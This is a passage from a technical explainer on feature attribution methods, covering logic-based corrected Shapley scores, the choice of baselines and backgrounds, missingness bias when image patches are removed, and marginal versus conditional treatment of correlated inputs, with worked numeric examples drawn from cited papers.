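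This reply works well for irrelevant inputs with nonzero scores. It is less convincing for the first decision tree, where x₁ alone fixes the output but scores zero. The zero is a correct average of effects that cancel, but a reader who sees only the three scores would probably conclude, wrongly, that x₁ doesn't matter.

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, rejected *A Refutation* in 2023. Huang and Marques-Silva disclose the rejection and recommend reading the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, accepted a heavily revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

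Marques-Silva now takes a narrower position than the early titles suggest. He says that Shapley's theory is sound and that the choice of v is at fault. Sundararajan and Najmi also trace disagreements between Shapley methods to v, and they propose a single baseline as the remedy. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) consider that inadequate too in *The Explanation Game*. EITHER shows why, since with a = 1 and b = 0, a baseline of zeros gives scores of 1 and 0, in line with relevance, but a baseline of ones gives both inputs zero.

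### Corrected scores

Marques-Silva describes two replacements for v. The milder one sets v(S) to the probability that the output stays the same when only the inputs in S keep their values. This removes the mismatches caused by averaging class labels, as in the first decision tree. It doesn't help when the only possible outputs are 0 and 1, because the new v(S) is then either the expected output or 1 minus it, so the scores keep their sizes and at most change sign.

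The stronger replacement uses the guarantee itself:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the output, and 0 otherwise

This makes v one of Shapley's simple games, with the sufficient sets as the winning coalitions. An input's score is the share of orderings in which adding it makes the set sufficient. Political scientists measure voting power the same way, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

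Fixing an irrelevant input never changes whether the output is guaranteed, so that input scores zero. Fixing a relevant input does change this when the only inputs already fixed are the others in one of its sufficient reasons, so its score is positive. The corrected scores therefore remove all five mismatches in the table. They are 1/6, 2/3, 0 and 1/6 for the four-input model, and 1, 0 and 0 for both decision trees.

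Unlike ordinary Shapley values, these scores don't show whether an input raised or lowered the output, or by how much, because they are never negative and always add up to 1. They also don't distinguish redundant causes from joint causes. When a = b = 1, each input scores 1/2 for both EITHER and BOTH, as it does with ordinary Shapley values and a baseline of zeros.

A more serious problem is that inputs that almost guarantee the output don't count as a sufficient reason. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who have a clean credit record and a branch code other than 7, and rejects all others. Half of applicants have clean records, and there are 1,000 equally likely branch codes. An applicant with a clean record and branch code 3 is approved.

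| Score | Clean record | Branch code |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the expected output | 0.49975 | 0.00075 |
| Corrected score | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The clean record alone makes approval 99.9% likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the only sufficient reason contains both inputs. The corrected scores for the two inputs are equal. They would be equal even if no branch used the code 7, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible combination of input values, including combinations that never occur. Someone certifying a safety system may want to know about such an exception. But for most applicants, the equal scores would be at least as misleading as the ones Marques-Silva criticizes.

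One could restrict the guarantee to realistic inputs or accept a high probability instead of certainty. Marques-Silva lists both as topics that researchers in logic-based explanation have studied. One must then decide which inputs are realistic or how high the probability must be, choices that the strict definition avoids.

### The cost of checking guarantees

Whether someone can find even one sufficient reason depends on the type of model. Marques-Silva summarizes progress up to 2024:

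| Model | Finding one sufficient reason |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, Naive Bayes, classifiers whose output never falls as an input rises | fast in theory and practice |
| Random forests, boosted trees, decision lists | hard in theory, efficient in practice |
| Neural networks | hard in theory, some success in practice |
| Bayesian networks | hard in theory and practice |

Computing corrected scores exactly takes far more than finding one sufficient reason. It also determines which inputs are relevant, a task that can be harder than computing ordinary Shapley values. For Boolean circuits called d-DNNFs, ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently, but deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete, so it probably has no efficient algorithm. Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out in their first paper that any corrected score would face this obstacle.

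The prototype tool nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores by sampling random orders of the inputs, aiming for an error of at most 0.0015 with a probability of 98.5%. By the usual formula for sampling error, this can take about 650,000 orders, each needing several logical checks. Marques-Silva considers so many checks unrealistic for a highly complex model.

nuSHAP therefore checks a list of recorded inputs and outputs instead of the model. A set S passes if no row in the list matches the case on S but has a different output. With m inputs and n rows, the time for one check grows in proportion to m × n, whatever the type of model. If the list contains only real applicants and no branch uses the code 7, a clean record passes by itself, which fixes the bank example.

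But a set of inputs can also pass because no row in the list matches its fixed values. In a list of 3,000 random rows of binary inputs, fixing 15 inputs would usually leave no matching row, so almost any 15 inputs would appear to guarantee the output. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that explanations computed from a sample may not match those computed from the model. This matters most for inputs with many parts, such as images, because any practical list covers a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

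### Testing nuSHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the shap library on 11 datasets, using 50 cases from each tabular dataset and 20 handwritten digits. Both tools used the same rows, which shap had sampled. They compared the tools' input rankings using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 if the leading inputs match in order and 0 if the rankings share no leading inputs.

When shap's scores were ranked by absolute value, the average overlap was 0.84 for iris flowers (4 inputs), 0.31 for the adult income data (14 inputs), 0.08 for insurance customers (85 inputs) and 0.00 for the digits (784 pixels). Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that shap's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests.

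The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it uses nuSHAP's ranking as the correct one. It shows that the two scores usually disagree, which is expected because they have different value functions. Sampling error in shap may also contribute to the disagreement on the larger datasets, but not on the iris and income data, where shap used its exact method. For the digits, nuSHAP had only about 2,930 rows per case, so its own ranking may be a poor guide to the network. A better test would use models whose sufficient reasons are known exactly and check whether people make better decisions with one score than with the other.

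nuSHAP took 49 seconds per digit, compared with 281 for shap, but was slower on several small datasets. The times may not be comparable, since nuSHAP reused outputs that shap had already collected.

### Sufficient reasons in large networks

Even with unlimited computing power, sufficient reasons for a large network might be too big to help a reader. A contrastive explanation is a set of inputs that can be changed to alter the model's answer, as in an adversarial example. Every sufficient reason must include at least one input from every contrastive explanation. If changing any one of 10,000 pixels could flip a network's label, each sufficient reason would contain all 10,000. Networks that are easy to fool in many places therefore have large sufficient reasons.

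Some of the recent progress on neural networks comes from distance-restricted explanations, which guarantee the output only for inputs close to the original. Restricting the distance makes the guarantee easier to satisfy and can shorten the list of features, but the person asking for the explanation has to choose the distance.

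## Baselines: what stands in for a missing input

A sufficient reason has to hold for every value the other inputs could take. Removal scores and Shapley values need only a few replacement values, which takes much less computation but makes the scores depend on which ones we choose. Suppose f = 2x₁ + 3x₂, and we want to explain its output at (1, 0), which is 2.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
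|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Removal scores, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give these numbers because the model is linear. Each score is the input's weight times its difference from the baseline. Changing the method therefore can't settle whether x₂ matters here. That input has no effect against the first baseline and the largest effect against the other two.

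### Inputs that match the baseline

The score for x₂ is zero against the baseline (0, 0) because x₂ is already 0. In any model, replacing an input that equals its baseline value changes nothing in any coalition, so its removal score and Shapley value are both zero. Integrated gradients also gives zero, because it multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. A zero score doesn't show that the model ignores the input, since x₂ has the larger weight in the example.

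A black baseline gives dark objects too little credit. If a classifier recognizes a black cat by its fur, filling the fur with black leaves the photograph unchanged, so the fur scores zero. Integrated gradients also tends to give nearly black pixels low scores, because it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a baseline of zeros is the default in many programs but "often pathological", since black pixels are themselves features. When preprocessing makes zero grey, as it probably did for Zeiler and Fergus, a baseline of zeros gives grey objects too little credit instead.

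Setting each pixel to whichever extreme is farthest from its own value ensures that no pixel equals its baseline. But the result is a crude negative of the original image, so the outline of the object remains, and v(S) depends on the original values of the absent parts. Covert, Lundberg and Lee's second requirement for removal rules excludes such dependence.

### Options for images and tables

Each baseline sets a different question.

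| Baseline | Question: why this output rather than the output for… | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Black | a black image? | dark objects get little or no credit |
| Grey | a plain grey image? | grey objects get little credit, and the network may still favour some class |
| Blur | a blurred copy of this image? | colours and large shapes remain, so they get little credit |
| Mean | the average input? | no real case may look like it |
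| Random training examples | a range of ordinary cases? | common values get little credit |
| A chosen comparison case | that case? | another reasonable choice may give different scores |

For photographs, the mean is close to plain grey, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this is true of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a table, the mean can be a value that no one has. If 60% of applicants own a home and the column records this as 0 or 1, its mean is 0.6. Using the most common value in each column avoids this, but the resulting combination may not match any real applicant.

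*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) defines a neutral baseline as one on the decision boundary, where the network favours neither class. Many inputs lie on that boundary, so this definition narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. The paper also reviews earlier comparisons, one of which found that mean images gave better results than zeros. Another tested zeros, two kinds of noise, blurred images and the farthest-value baseline, and found that none was best for its task.

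The best baseline can also vary from network to network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines with a variant of integrated gradients and found no systematic pattern across networks. On one measure of explanation quality, blur did better than the mean colour for EVA-02, a vision transformer (0.911 to 0.896), but the mean colour did better for ResNet-101, a convolutional network (0.682 to 0.672). Because these gaps are small, they are better evidence that no baseline is best for every network than they are for choosing either of these two.

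A chosen comparison case makes most sense as a baseline when the question already includes an alternative. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains why a network classifies a microscope slide as containing a tumour. The network receives each slide as patches, each represented by a list of numbers. A list of zeros may carry an unintended meaning, the dataset mean tends to favour the more common class, and a random slide may also contain a tumour, which weakens the contrast. The study therefore uses patches from tumour-free slides. This choice fits the question "why tumour rather than no tumour?", but the attribution map also depends on which tumour-free slides serve as references.

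### Averaging over a background

A background distribution replaces the single baseline with many references. Under marginal absence, where the replacement values don't depend on the values present, the Shapley value for a background is the average of the Shapley values for its individual references. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove this in *The Explanation Game* (not the later paper of the same name by Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé). It follows from additivity, because v for the background is the average of the single-baseline versions of v.

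Merrick and Taly illustrate the choice of background with a model that recommends hiring an applicant as a furniture mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. This is BOTH with the inputs renamed. The prediction to explain is for a man who lifts well, and the background is the population of applicants.

| Reference | Share of applicants | Score for being male | Score for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
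| Woman, poor lifter | 10% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Man, poor lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The model treats its two inputs identically, yet lifting gets nine times as much credit as being male. Nine in ten references are men, and being male gets no credit when the applicant is compared with another man. Someone checking the model for discrimination could conclude from the score of 0.05 for being male that sex hardly matters. Being male would get the full score of 1 if the applicant were compared with a woman who lifts well. This population includes no such woman, but the model still returns an output for her.

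When the background contains all combinations in equal shares, both inputs score 3/8, as they did for BOTH earlier. But equal shares can fill the background with cases that rarely occur. Merrick and Taly used a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and explained its low prediction for a well-educated person. When they drew every feature evenly from its range, capital gains scored −0.79 and the other four features scored between −0.03 and 0.04. When they drew references from the actual population, capital gains scored only −0.03. This person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of people in the data. Most references from the population therefore have the same value and contribute zero to the capital gains score, whereas an even draw almost never gives exactly zero capital gains.

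By completeness, switching from background A to background B changes the sum of the scores by the mean output for A minus the mean output for B. It doesn't determine how much each input's score changes. In the opening example, the baselines (0, 1) and (1.5, 0) both give an output of 3, so the scores add up to −1 in each case. But the scores are 2 and −3 for the first baseline, and −1 and 0 for the second.

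Averages can also hide large effects. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of the day had an average score of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest absolute score against more than 60% of the individual references. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, so the effects nearly cancelled in the average.

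You can see this by looking at the single-reference scores before averaging them, which also lets you estimate how precise the average is. With 100 random references, the hour scored −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0 and 5.1. So 100 references can be too few to determine even the sign of the score.

### References as contrasts

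Merrick and Taly treat each single-baseline explanation as an answer to "why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where r is the reference. They recommend choosing references to fit the question instead of leaving the choice to the software. They tested this on a model that predicts loan default. Their example was a high-income applicant who had a predicted risk of 0.28 and whom the lender would reject.

| Reference group | Mean output | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
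|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The sum of scores rises by 0.09, the difference between the two mean outputs. Merrick and Taly conclude that the usual background would mislead people into thinking that credit score, income and debt ratio didn't matter to the rejection. The increases are too large to be sampling error, but in this case the contrast only adds some minor reasons, and recently opened accounts remain the main one, with about half of the total.

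With a single reference r, the scores can be read as explaining why the model's output is f(x) rather than f(r), because completeness makes them add up to exactly f(x) − f(r). Completeness doesn't determine how to divide that difference among the features, so Shapley values and integrated gradients can both explain the same difference but give different scores. The Shapley value also uses the model's outputs for mixtures of x and r, which can be unrealistic even when x and r are both realistic.

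With a whole background, the explanation averages the answers to many such questions. Kumar and colleagues describe the usual SHAP question as "why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the mean output. They add that there may be no case with that output. In the earlier income-threshold model, for example, the mean output was 0.5, but every applicant gets 0 or 1.

*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also argues that the reference distribution should reflect the alternative outcome the person asking has in mind. It adds that people may want to exclude some features from the explanation, such as those they can't change. They can do this directly using the rule about matching values. If a rejected 52-year-old applicant is compared only with accepted 52-year-olds, age gets no credit. That suits someone looking for things to change, but it would hide age discrimination from an auditor.

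### Choosing references by their outputs

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, takes the standard question to be why a model gives a particular output rather than its average output. He argues that the references should be real cases whose outputs are close to that average. His program selects a fixed number of cases with outputs around the average, then shifts the selection until their mean output is as close to the average as possible. The program can also use another output level in place of the average, such as a decision threshold.

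His first test uses f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each have a mean of zero. The average output is 2. The scores below are averages over a million cases.

| Background | Mean output | Average score for x₁ | Average score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average input, (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| 100 random cases | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 101 cases with outputs near 2 | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 |

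The average input is a poor choice for this question because its output is 1 instead of 2, so the scores add up to the wrong difference. Using the whole population as the background would give a mean output of 2, as Hentschel's background does, so the advantage of Hentschel's background must come from using references whose outputs are each near 2, not from the total of the scores.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. The average score for x₂ is negative (−0.56) because the selected references have unusually high values of x₂. A few cases with very large outputs pull the overall average up to 2, so a typical case reaches that average only if its x₂ is high. Against the whole population, the scores for x₂ would average zero. Using the whole population compares a case with people in general, while using the selected references compares it with people who get average outputs.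 Both comparisons are reasonable, so "canonical" is too strong a term.

The method also needs enough cases near the chosen output. The loan model in the example gives everyone either 0 or 1, so no applicants are near 0.5, and widening the selection eventually includes everyone. Hentschel acknowledges that cases near the target can be scarce and recommends reporting how far the selected cases are from it. A decision threshold is often a more natural target for a rejected applicant, but a model whose outputs are mostly near 0 or 1 may have few cases there as well.

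In his second test, Hentschel explained the predictions of a network that recognizes handwritten digits in 8-by-8-pixel images. He measured how far each background's mean output was from the network's average output across all ten classes. The distance was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the mean image, 0.27 for 100 random images and 0.16 for his selection. Redrawing the random images changed about 8% of the ten most important pixels on average. His selection always gave the same scores because, like any fixed background, it involves no random draw. Retraining the network could still change which cases he selects.

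These tests support the argument that the background defines the comparison. They don't show that people make better decisions with Hentschel's scores, and neither test involves a large model. Hentschel also says that the method doesn't make the mixtures of x and r realistic.

### When blanking a patch changes the prediction

Filling patches with a plain colour creates an off-distribution input, an image unlike anything in the training data. The network still returns an output, but the blank patches may affect it more than the rest of the photograph does. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) called this effect missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

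When half of an image's 16-by-16-pixel patches were blacked out at random, the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph with scattered black squares looks something like a crossword. Predictions also changed quickly when the least prominent patches were removed first, so losing the object can't be the whole explanation. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones.

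Jain and colleagues then explained the network with LIME, using eight fill colours. The patches that LIME ranked highest with one colour matched those it ranked highest with another only slightly more than random rankings would. Mean and random colours biased the predictions similarly. Blurring caused less bias, but it also removed less information, since people could still roughly identify fully blurred photographs.

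This matters more for Shapley values than for occlusion. Occlusion blanks one of 196 patches at a time. A patch's Shapley value averages the changes in the prediction when the patch is added in random orders. The patch is equally likely to enter at any point, so about three-quarters of those changes come from images with more than a quarter of their patches missing. For a network like ResNet-50, Jain and colleagues found that predictions on such images were the least related to the photograph. Occlusion with large patches has the same problem.

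### Dropping patches and training with masks

Vision transformers can process an image with patches missing, so a removed patch needs no replacement colour. They cut the image into patches, turn each one into a token that includes the patch's position, and process the tokens as a set. Deleting a token before the main layers run removes its patch. A convolutional network can't do this because it slides filters across a complete grid of pixels.

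When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from ViT-S, a small vision transformer, it kept its original predictions for much longer than ResNet-50 did and did not shift towards predicting crosswords. In another test, they removed the people from 21,634 photographs, and the transformer's labels for other objects changed less than ResNet-50's. ViT-S also did far better than ResNet-50 when both received blacked-out patches, so some of its advantage comes from the transformer itself, although dropping tokens helped further.

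The other remedy is to train the network on incomplete images. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches of each image blacked out, which greatly reduced the bias. Retraining made little difference to ViT-S, and they concluded that transformers don't need it. The usual objection to retraining still applies to convolutional networks, since the scores describe the retrained network rather than the original.

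Another approach is to train a second network, called a surrogate, to compute v(S), while the original model still makes the predictions. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, start with a copy of the original transformer. At each training step they hide a random number of patches, by blocking the other tokens from attending to them, and adjust the copy so that its output matches the original's output for the full image. Because the copy gets no information about what the hidden patches contain, the best match it can learn is the original's average output over images that share the visible patches. This average is one of several ways to define a missing input when inputs are correlated.

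Covert, Kim and Lee compared this with several ways of removing patches from the unmodified network. Most worked well with fewer than 25% of patches missing. Beyond that, the unmodified networks' outputs differed increasingly from those for the full images, even when the program hid tokens instead of replacing pixels. After training with masks, hiding tokens and setting patches to zero worked about equally well, and both beat every method without such training.

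This conflicts with Jain and colleagues' view that transformers don't need retraining. The two studies used different transformers and datasets. Jain and colleagues mainly checked whether the top class changed, while Covert, Kim and Lee also measured changes in all the class probabilities, which Shapley values depend on. Covert, Kim and Lee's result is therefore more relevant to Shapley values, and it supports training with masks whenever many patches will be missing.

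### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 baselines for images, including single colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels, and found that those that removed more information also produced stranger images. They measured the information removed by how far the network's logits fell. They measured strangeness by comparing the network's internal activity for the altered image with its activity for the nearest training image. None of the 11 baselines did well on both measures.

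Picard and colleagues also gave the network images that consisted entirely of a baseline. If a baseline carried no information, every class should get nearly the same logit, but for most baselines the network confidently predicted particular classes. An image that looks empty to a person can therefore be evidence for a class, and the scores then measure the difference from that prediction rather than from a neutral one.

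Filling the gap with a generative model makes the image look more natural, but it can restore the removed evidence. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. Removing some of the snow hardly changes the network's output, because the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The generative model also replaces a removed dog with snow, which adds evidence for "husky".

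Their solution is to generate a baseline image for each network that brings the activity entering its last layer as close to zero as possible. This baseline balanced the two measures better than the others did. However, they designed it with those measures in mind, and even if the whole image produces no activity, a patch of it may not be neutral inside a photograph.

Some papers now use token dropping itself to analyse predictions. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes one token at a time, which is occlusion without a fill colour. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) keeps removing the most influential token until the prediction changes, for example from "polyp" to "no polyp". Removing one token leaves the image nearly complete, but the second method can remove many, and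 Covert, Kim and Lee's results suggest caution once more than a quarter are gone.

The size of a token also limits the detail of the map. *SpurLens* (2025) drops image tokens from models that take both images and text. One of them, Qwen2-VL, merges tokens in groups of four, so the smallest removable region is 28 by 28 pixels. Removing an object that covers only part of such a square also removes some of its surroundings.

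The broadest recent comparison, Sridhar, Xue and Wong's (2026) *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a vision transformer on medical scans and tissue images, a language model on medical questions, and boosted trees on patient tables. In one brain scan, blacking out areas away from a tumour changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Alternative replacement values gave inconsistent results across the datasets. Built-in support for missing values sometimes made the bias worse, including for the boosted trees on two of the three tables. This is probably because the trees send missing values down a default branch, and training data with few gaps contain little information for choosing that branch.

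Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the model's outputs instead of the images. They run the model on masked inputs and fit a formula that rescales, mixes and shifts its logits so that the predictions match those for the complete inputs. With two classes, the formula has six parameters. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each proportion of missing features, because the bias grows with that proportion. The correction often reduced the bias more than retraining the model or changing its architecture. On brain scans, it also improved the LIME and SHAP rankings by the researchers' measure.

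The measure of bias is fairly weak, though, because it only compares how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. If masking turned ten tumour predictions into healthy ones and ten healthy predictions into tumour ones, the measure would show no bias. The correction also works only on the final logits, so it can't recover evidence that the network failed to use in a masked image. The correction needs only the logits for complete and masked inputs, so it is practical for models that no one can retrain. If the same correction also changes the output for the complete input, the Shapley values add up to a difference in the corrected model's output, not in the output that the patient or doctor received.

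## Correlated inputs: three meanings of absence

Most of the baselines and backgrounds described so far replace absent inputs without regard to the present ones. But inputs are usually correlated, so the present values carry information about the absent ones. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income and ignores the number of cars in the household. Richer households tend to own more cars, so someone who knows only the number of cars can better guess the income, and therefore the model's output. If v(S) includes guesses of this kind, the number of cars gets part of the credit for an output it can't affect, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

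### One model, three value functions

An example is the model f = x₁, which returns its first input and ignores its second. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The case to explain is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the difference to explain is 1.

In the definitions below, E means an average, and Y is a case drawn from the population. The "do" notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means setting something to a value rather than observing that it has that value.

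| Absence | v(S) | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | E[f(x on S, Y elsewhere)] | absent inputs vary as they do in the whole population |
| Conditional | E[f(Y) given that Y matches x on S] | only cases that match the present values |
| Causal | E[f(Y) given do(Y = x on S)] | cases that would result from setting the present features to these values in the real world |

Under every definition, v is 0 when no inputs are present and 1 whenever x₁ is present. The definitions differ only in v({2}), the output when only the unused input is present.

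Under marginal absence, we average over x₁ without taking x₂ into account, so v({2}) is 0. Under conditional absence, v({2}) is 0.8, because x₁ averages 0.8 among cases with x₂ = 1. Under causal absence, v({2}) depends on why the inputs are correlated. It is 0.8 if x₂ causes x₁, because setting x₂ to 1 raises the average x₁ to 0.8, but 0 if x₁ causes x₂, because setting x₂ then has no effect on x₁.

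| Absence | v({2}) | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The conditional score for x₁ is 0.6, the average of the 1 it adds when it comes first and the 0.2 it adds after x₂. The score for x₂ is 0.4, the average of the 0.8 it adds when it comes first and the 0 it adds after x₁.

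Conditional scores can also change when the output doesn't. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output is still 1 and the marginal scores are still 1 and 0. But the expected output given x₂ alone is now −0.8, so the conditional scores are 1.4 and −0.4.

Part of the dispute does not apply to removal scores, because an unused input scores 0 under all three definitions. The score for x₁ still depends on the definition. It is 1 under marginal absence but 0.2 under conditional absence, because x₂ largely predicts the missing value. Prediction difference analysis gives low scores to predictable pixels for the same reason.

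### Names in the literature

Many papers call marginal absence "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional absence "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of possible inputs that real data occupy. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the third definition and called it "causal" because other papers already used "interventional" for the marginal one.

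Some papers use "marginal" for a different way of drawing the absent inputs. If height and weight are both absent, marginal absence as defined here takes both from the same randomly chosen person. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a "joint-marginal" variant that draws each separately, so height and weight can come from different people.

"Marginal" and "conditional" can have the opposite effects in other measures of importance. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines "marginal importance" as how well an input predicts the target by itself, and "conditional importance" as what it adds once all the other inputs are known. If the target is x₁, then x₂ has a marginal importance of 0.64 (the share of the variance it explains) and a conditional importance of 0. Shapley values instead give x₂ credit under conditional absence and none under marginal absence.

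### The case for marginal absence

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers a program receives. July is warmer than January, but typing "July" into a program in January doesn't change the value in its temperature field. They argue that to explain the program, we need to know only that its inputs cause its output, not how the features affect each other in the world. Setting some inputs then leaves the others unchanged, and averaging the output over the others gives marginal absence.

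On this view, conditional absence mixes an input's effect on the output with the information it gives about other inputs. If x₁ and x₂ have a common cause, observing x₁ changes what we expect x₂ to be. The expected output may then change because of x₂, but x₁ gets some of the credit for that change.

Janzing and colleagues' simplest example is f = x₁ with two binary inputs that always match. When both are 1, the conditional scores are 1/4 each, although the model ignores x₂. The marginal scores are 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Knowing x₂ changes the conditional v, so the conditional scores don't break the dummy axiom.

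Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional absence and used marginal absence only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal absence was the right quantity from the start, and they warn against "improving" the approximation.

They also ran numerical tests on linear models, taking the correct score for an input to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. The marginal scores came much closer to this than the conditional ones. But for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal scores had to match it apart from sampling error, and the tests add little to the argument.

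On the other side, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for linear models. They too judge methods against their own definition, by how close the results come to the "true Shapley values", meaning the conditional ones. Tests like these show how well a program computes values under one definition, but not which definition to use.

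### Unused inputs and duplicated columns

Sundararajan and Najmi showed that unused inputs get credit in practice as well as in theory. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements. The fitting method, Lasso, sets many coefficients to zero, and the final model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. The other seven inputs still got nonzero conditional scores.

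Correlation may not account for all of that credit. To find v(S), Sundararajan and Najmi averaged the model's output over patients who matched the case on S. With continuous measurements, often no other patient matches exactly, so the average covers only the patient being explained. In the example f = x₁, v({2}) would then be 1 instead of 0.8, and both inputs would score 1/2 even if they were independent. Sundararajan and Najmi also tried counting patients as matches if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the case's, but the scores changed with the width, and they saw no clear way to choose it.

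In a fairness review, a conditional score could lead the reviewer to think that a model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't. The opposite error is also possible, because someone can hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute from marginal explanations.

Conditional scores also depend on which columns we include. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with inputs A and B and add a column C that is an exact copy of B. The score for A changes as follows:

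without C: 1/2 × (what A adds alone) + 1/2 × (what A adds once B is known)

with C: 1/3 × (what A adds alone) + 2/3 × (what A adds once B is known)

Adding C makes it more likely that B's information comes before A in a random order. If A adds the same amount whether it comes before or after that information, its score stays the same. Otherwise its score changes, even though the model makes the same prediction for every real case.

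In the example f = x₁, adding a copy of x₂ lowers the score for x₁ from 0.60 to 0.47. The two columns that the model ignores get 0.27 each, or 0.53 together, which is more than x₁ gets. With nine identical columns in place of x₂, the score for x₁ falls to 0.28. Marginal scores don't change when we add a column that the model ignores.

Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could disagree for this reason if one included a harmless-looking column that duplicates a sensitive one and the other omitted it.

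### The case for conditional absence

Aas and colleagues take v(S) to represent the model's output when we know only the inputs in S. The natural guess for that output is the conditional average, which has the smallest expected squared error. Under this reading, ignoring the correlation in the example throws away information, because if we know that x₂ = 1, an output of 0.8 is a better guess than 0.

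The main complaint about marginal absence is that it runs the model on cases that can't exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from US census data, in which a person whose marital status is "never married" can be given the relationship "husband" from someone else's record. Kumar and colleagues describe a table in which the third column is the product of the other two. If the first two columns hold 2 and 3, the third must be 6, but marginal absence replaces the 6 with values from other rows. The model wasn't trained on such impossible rows, yet its outputs for them affect the explanation of a real one, and blanked images raise the same problem.

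Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) add in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal scores can differ between models that make the same predictions on all real data. Suppose two columns hold readings from two thermometers that always agree, and both read 1 on a scale where the average is 0.

| Model | Output | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
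| x₂ | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | 1 | 5 and −4 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Frye and colleagues consider the conditional result better because the three models behave identically on the data. But an engineer might prefer the marginal scores, because the three models would respond very differently if the first thermometer broke, and only the marginal scores reflect that difference.

Frye and colleagues' outlier test is better evidence than a comparison with either kind of Shapley value. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In normal cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every case correctly, so they counted an explanation of an outlier as right only if those five features had the five highest scores.

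A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong with the most noise. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level. Marginal absence failed because combining two normal cases with different hidden values creates a new outlier, so the detector was already reporting outliers before the five unusual features were added.

The definition of a right answer here doesn't assume either value function, but the test is to find which features break a correlation, and that suits conditional absence. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact distribution of the data, which people working with real data don't.

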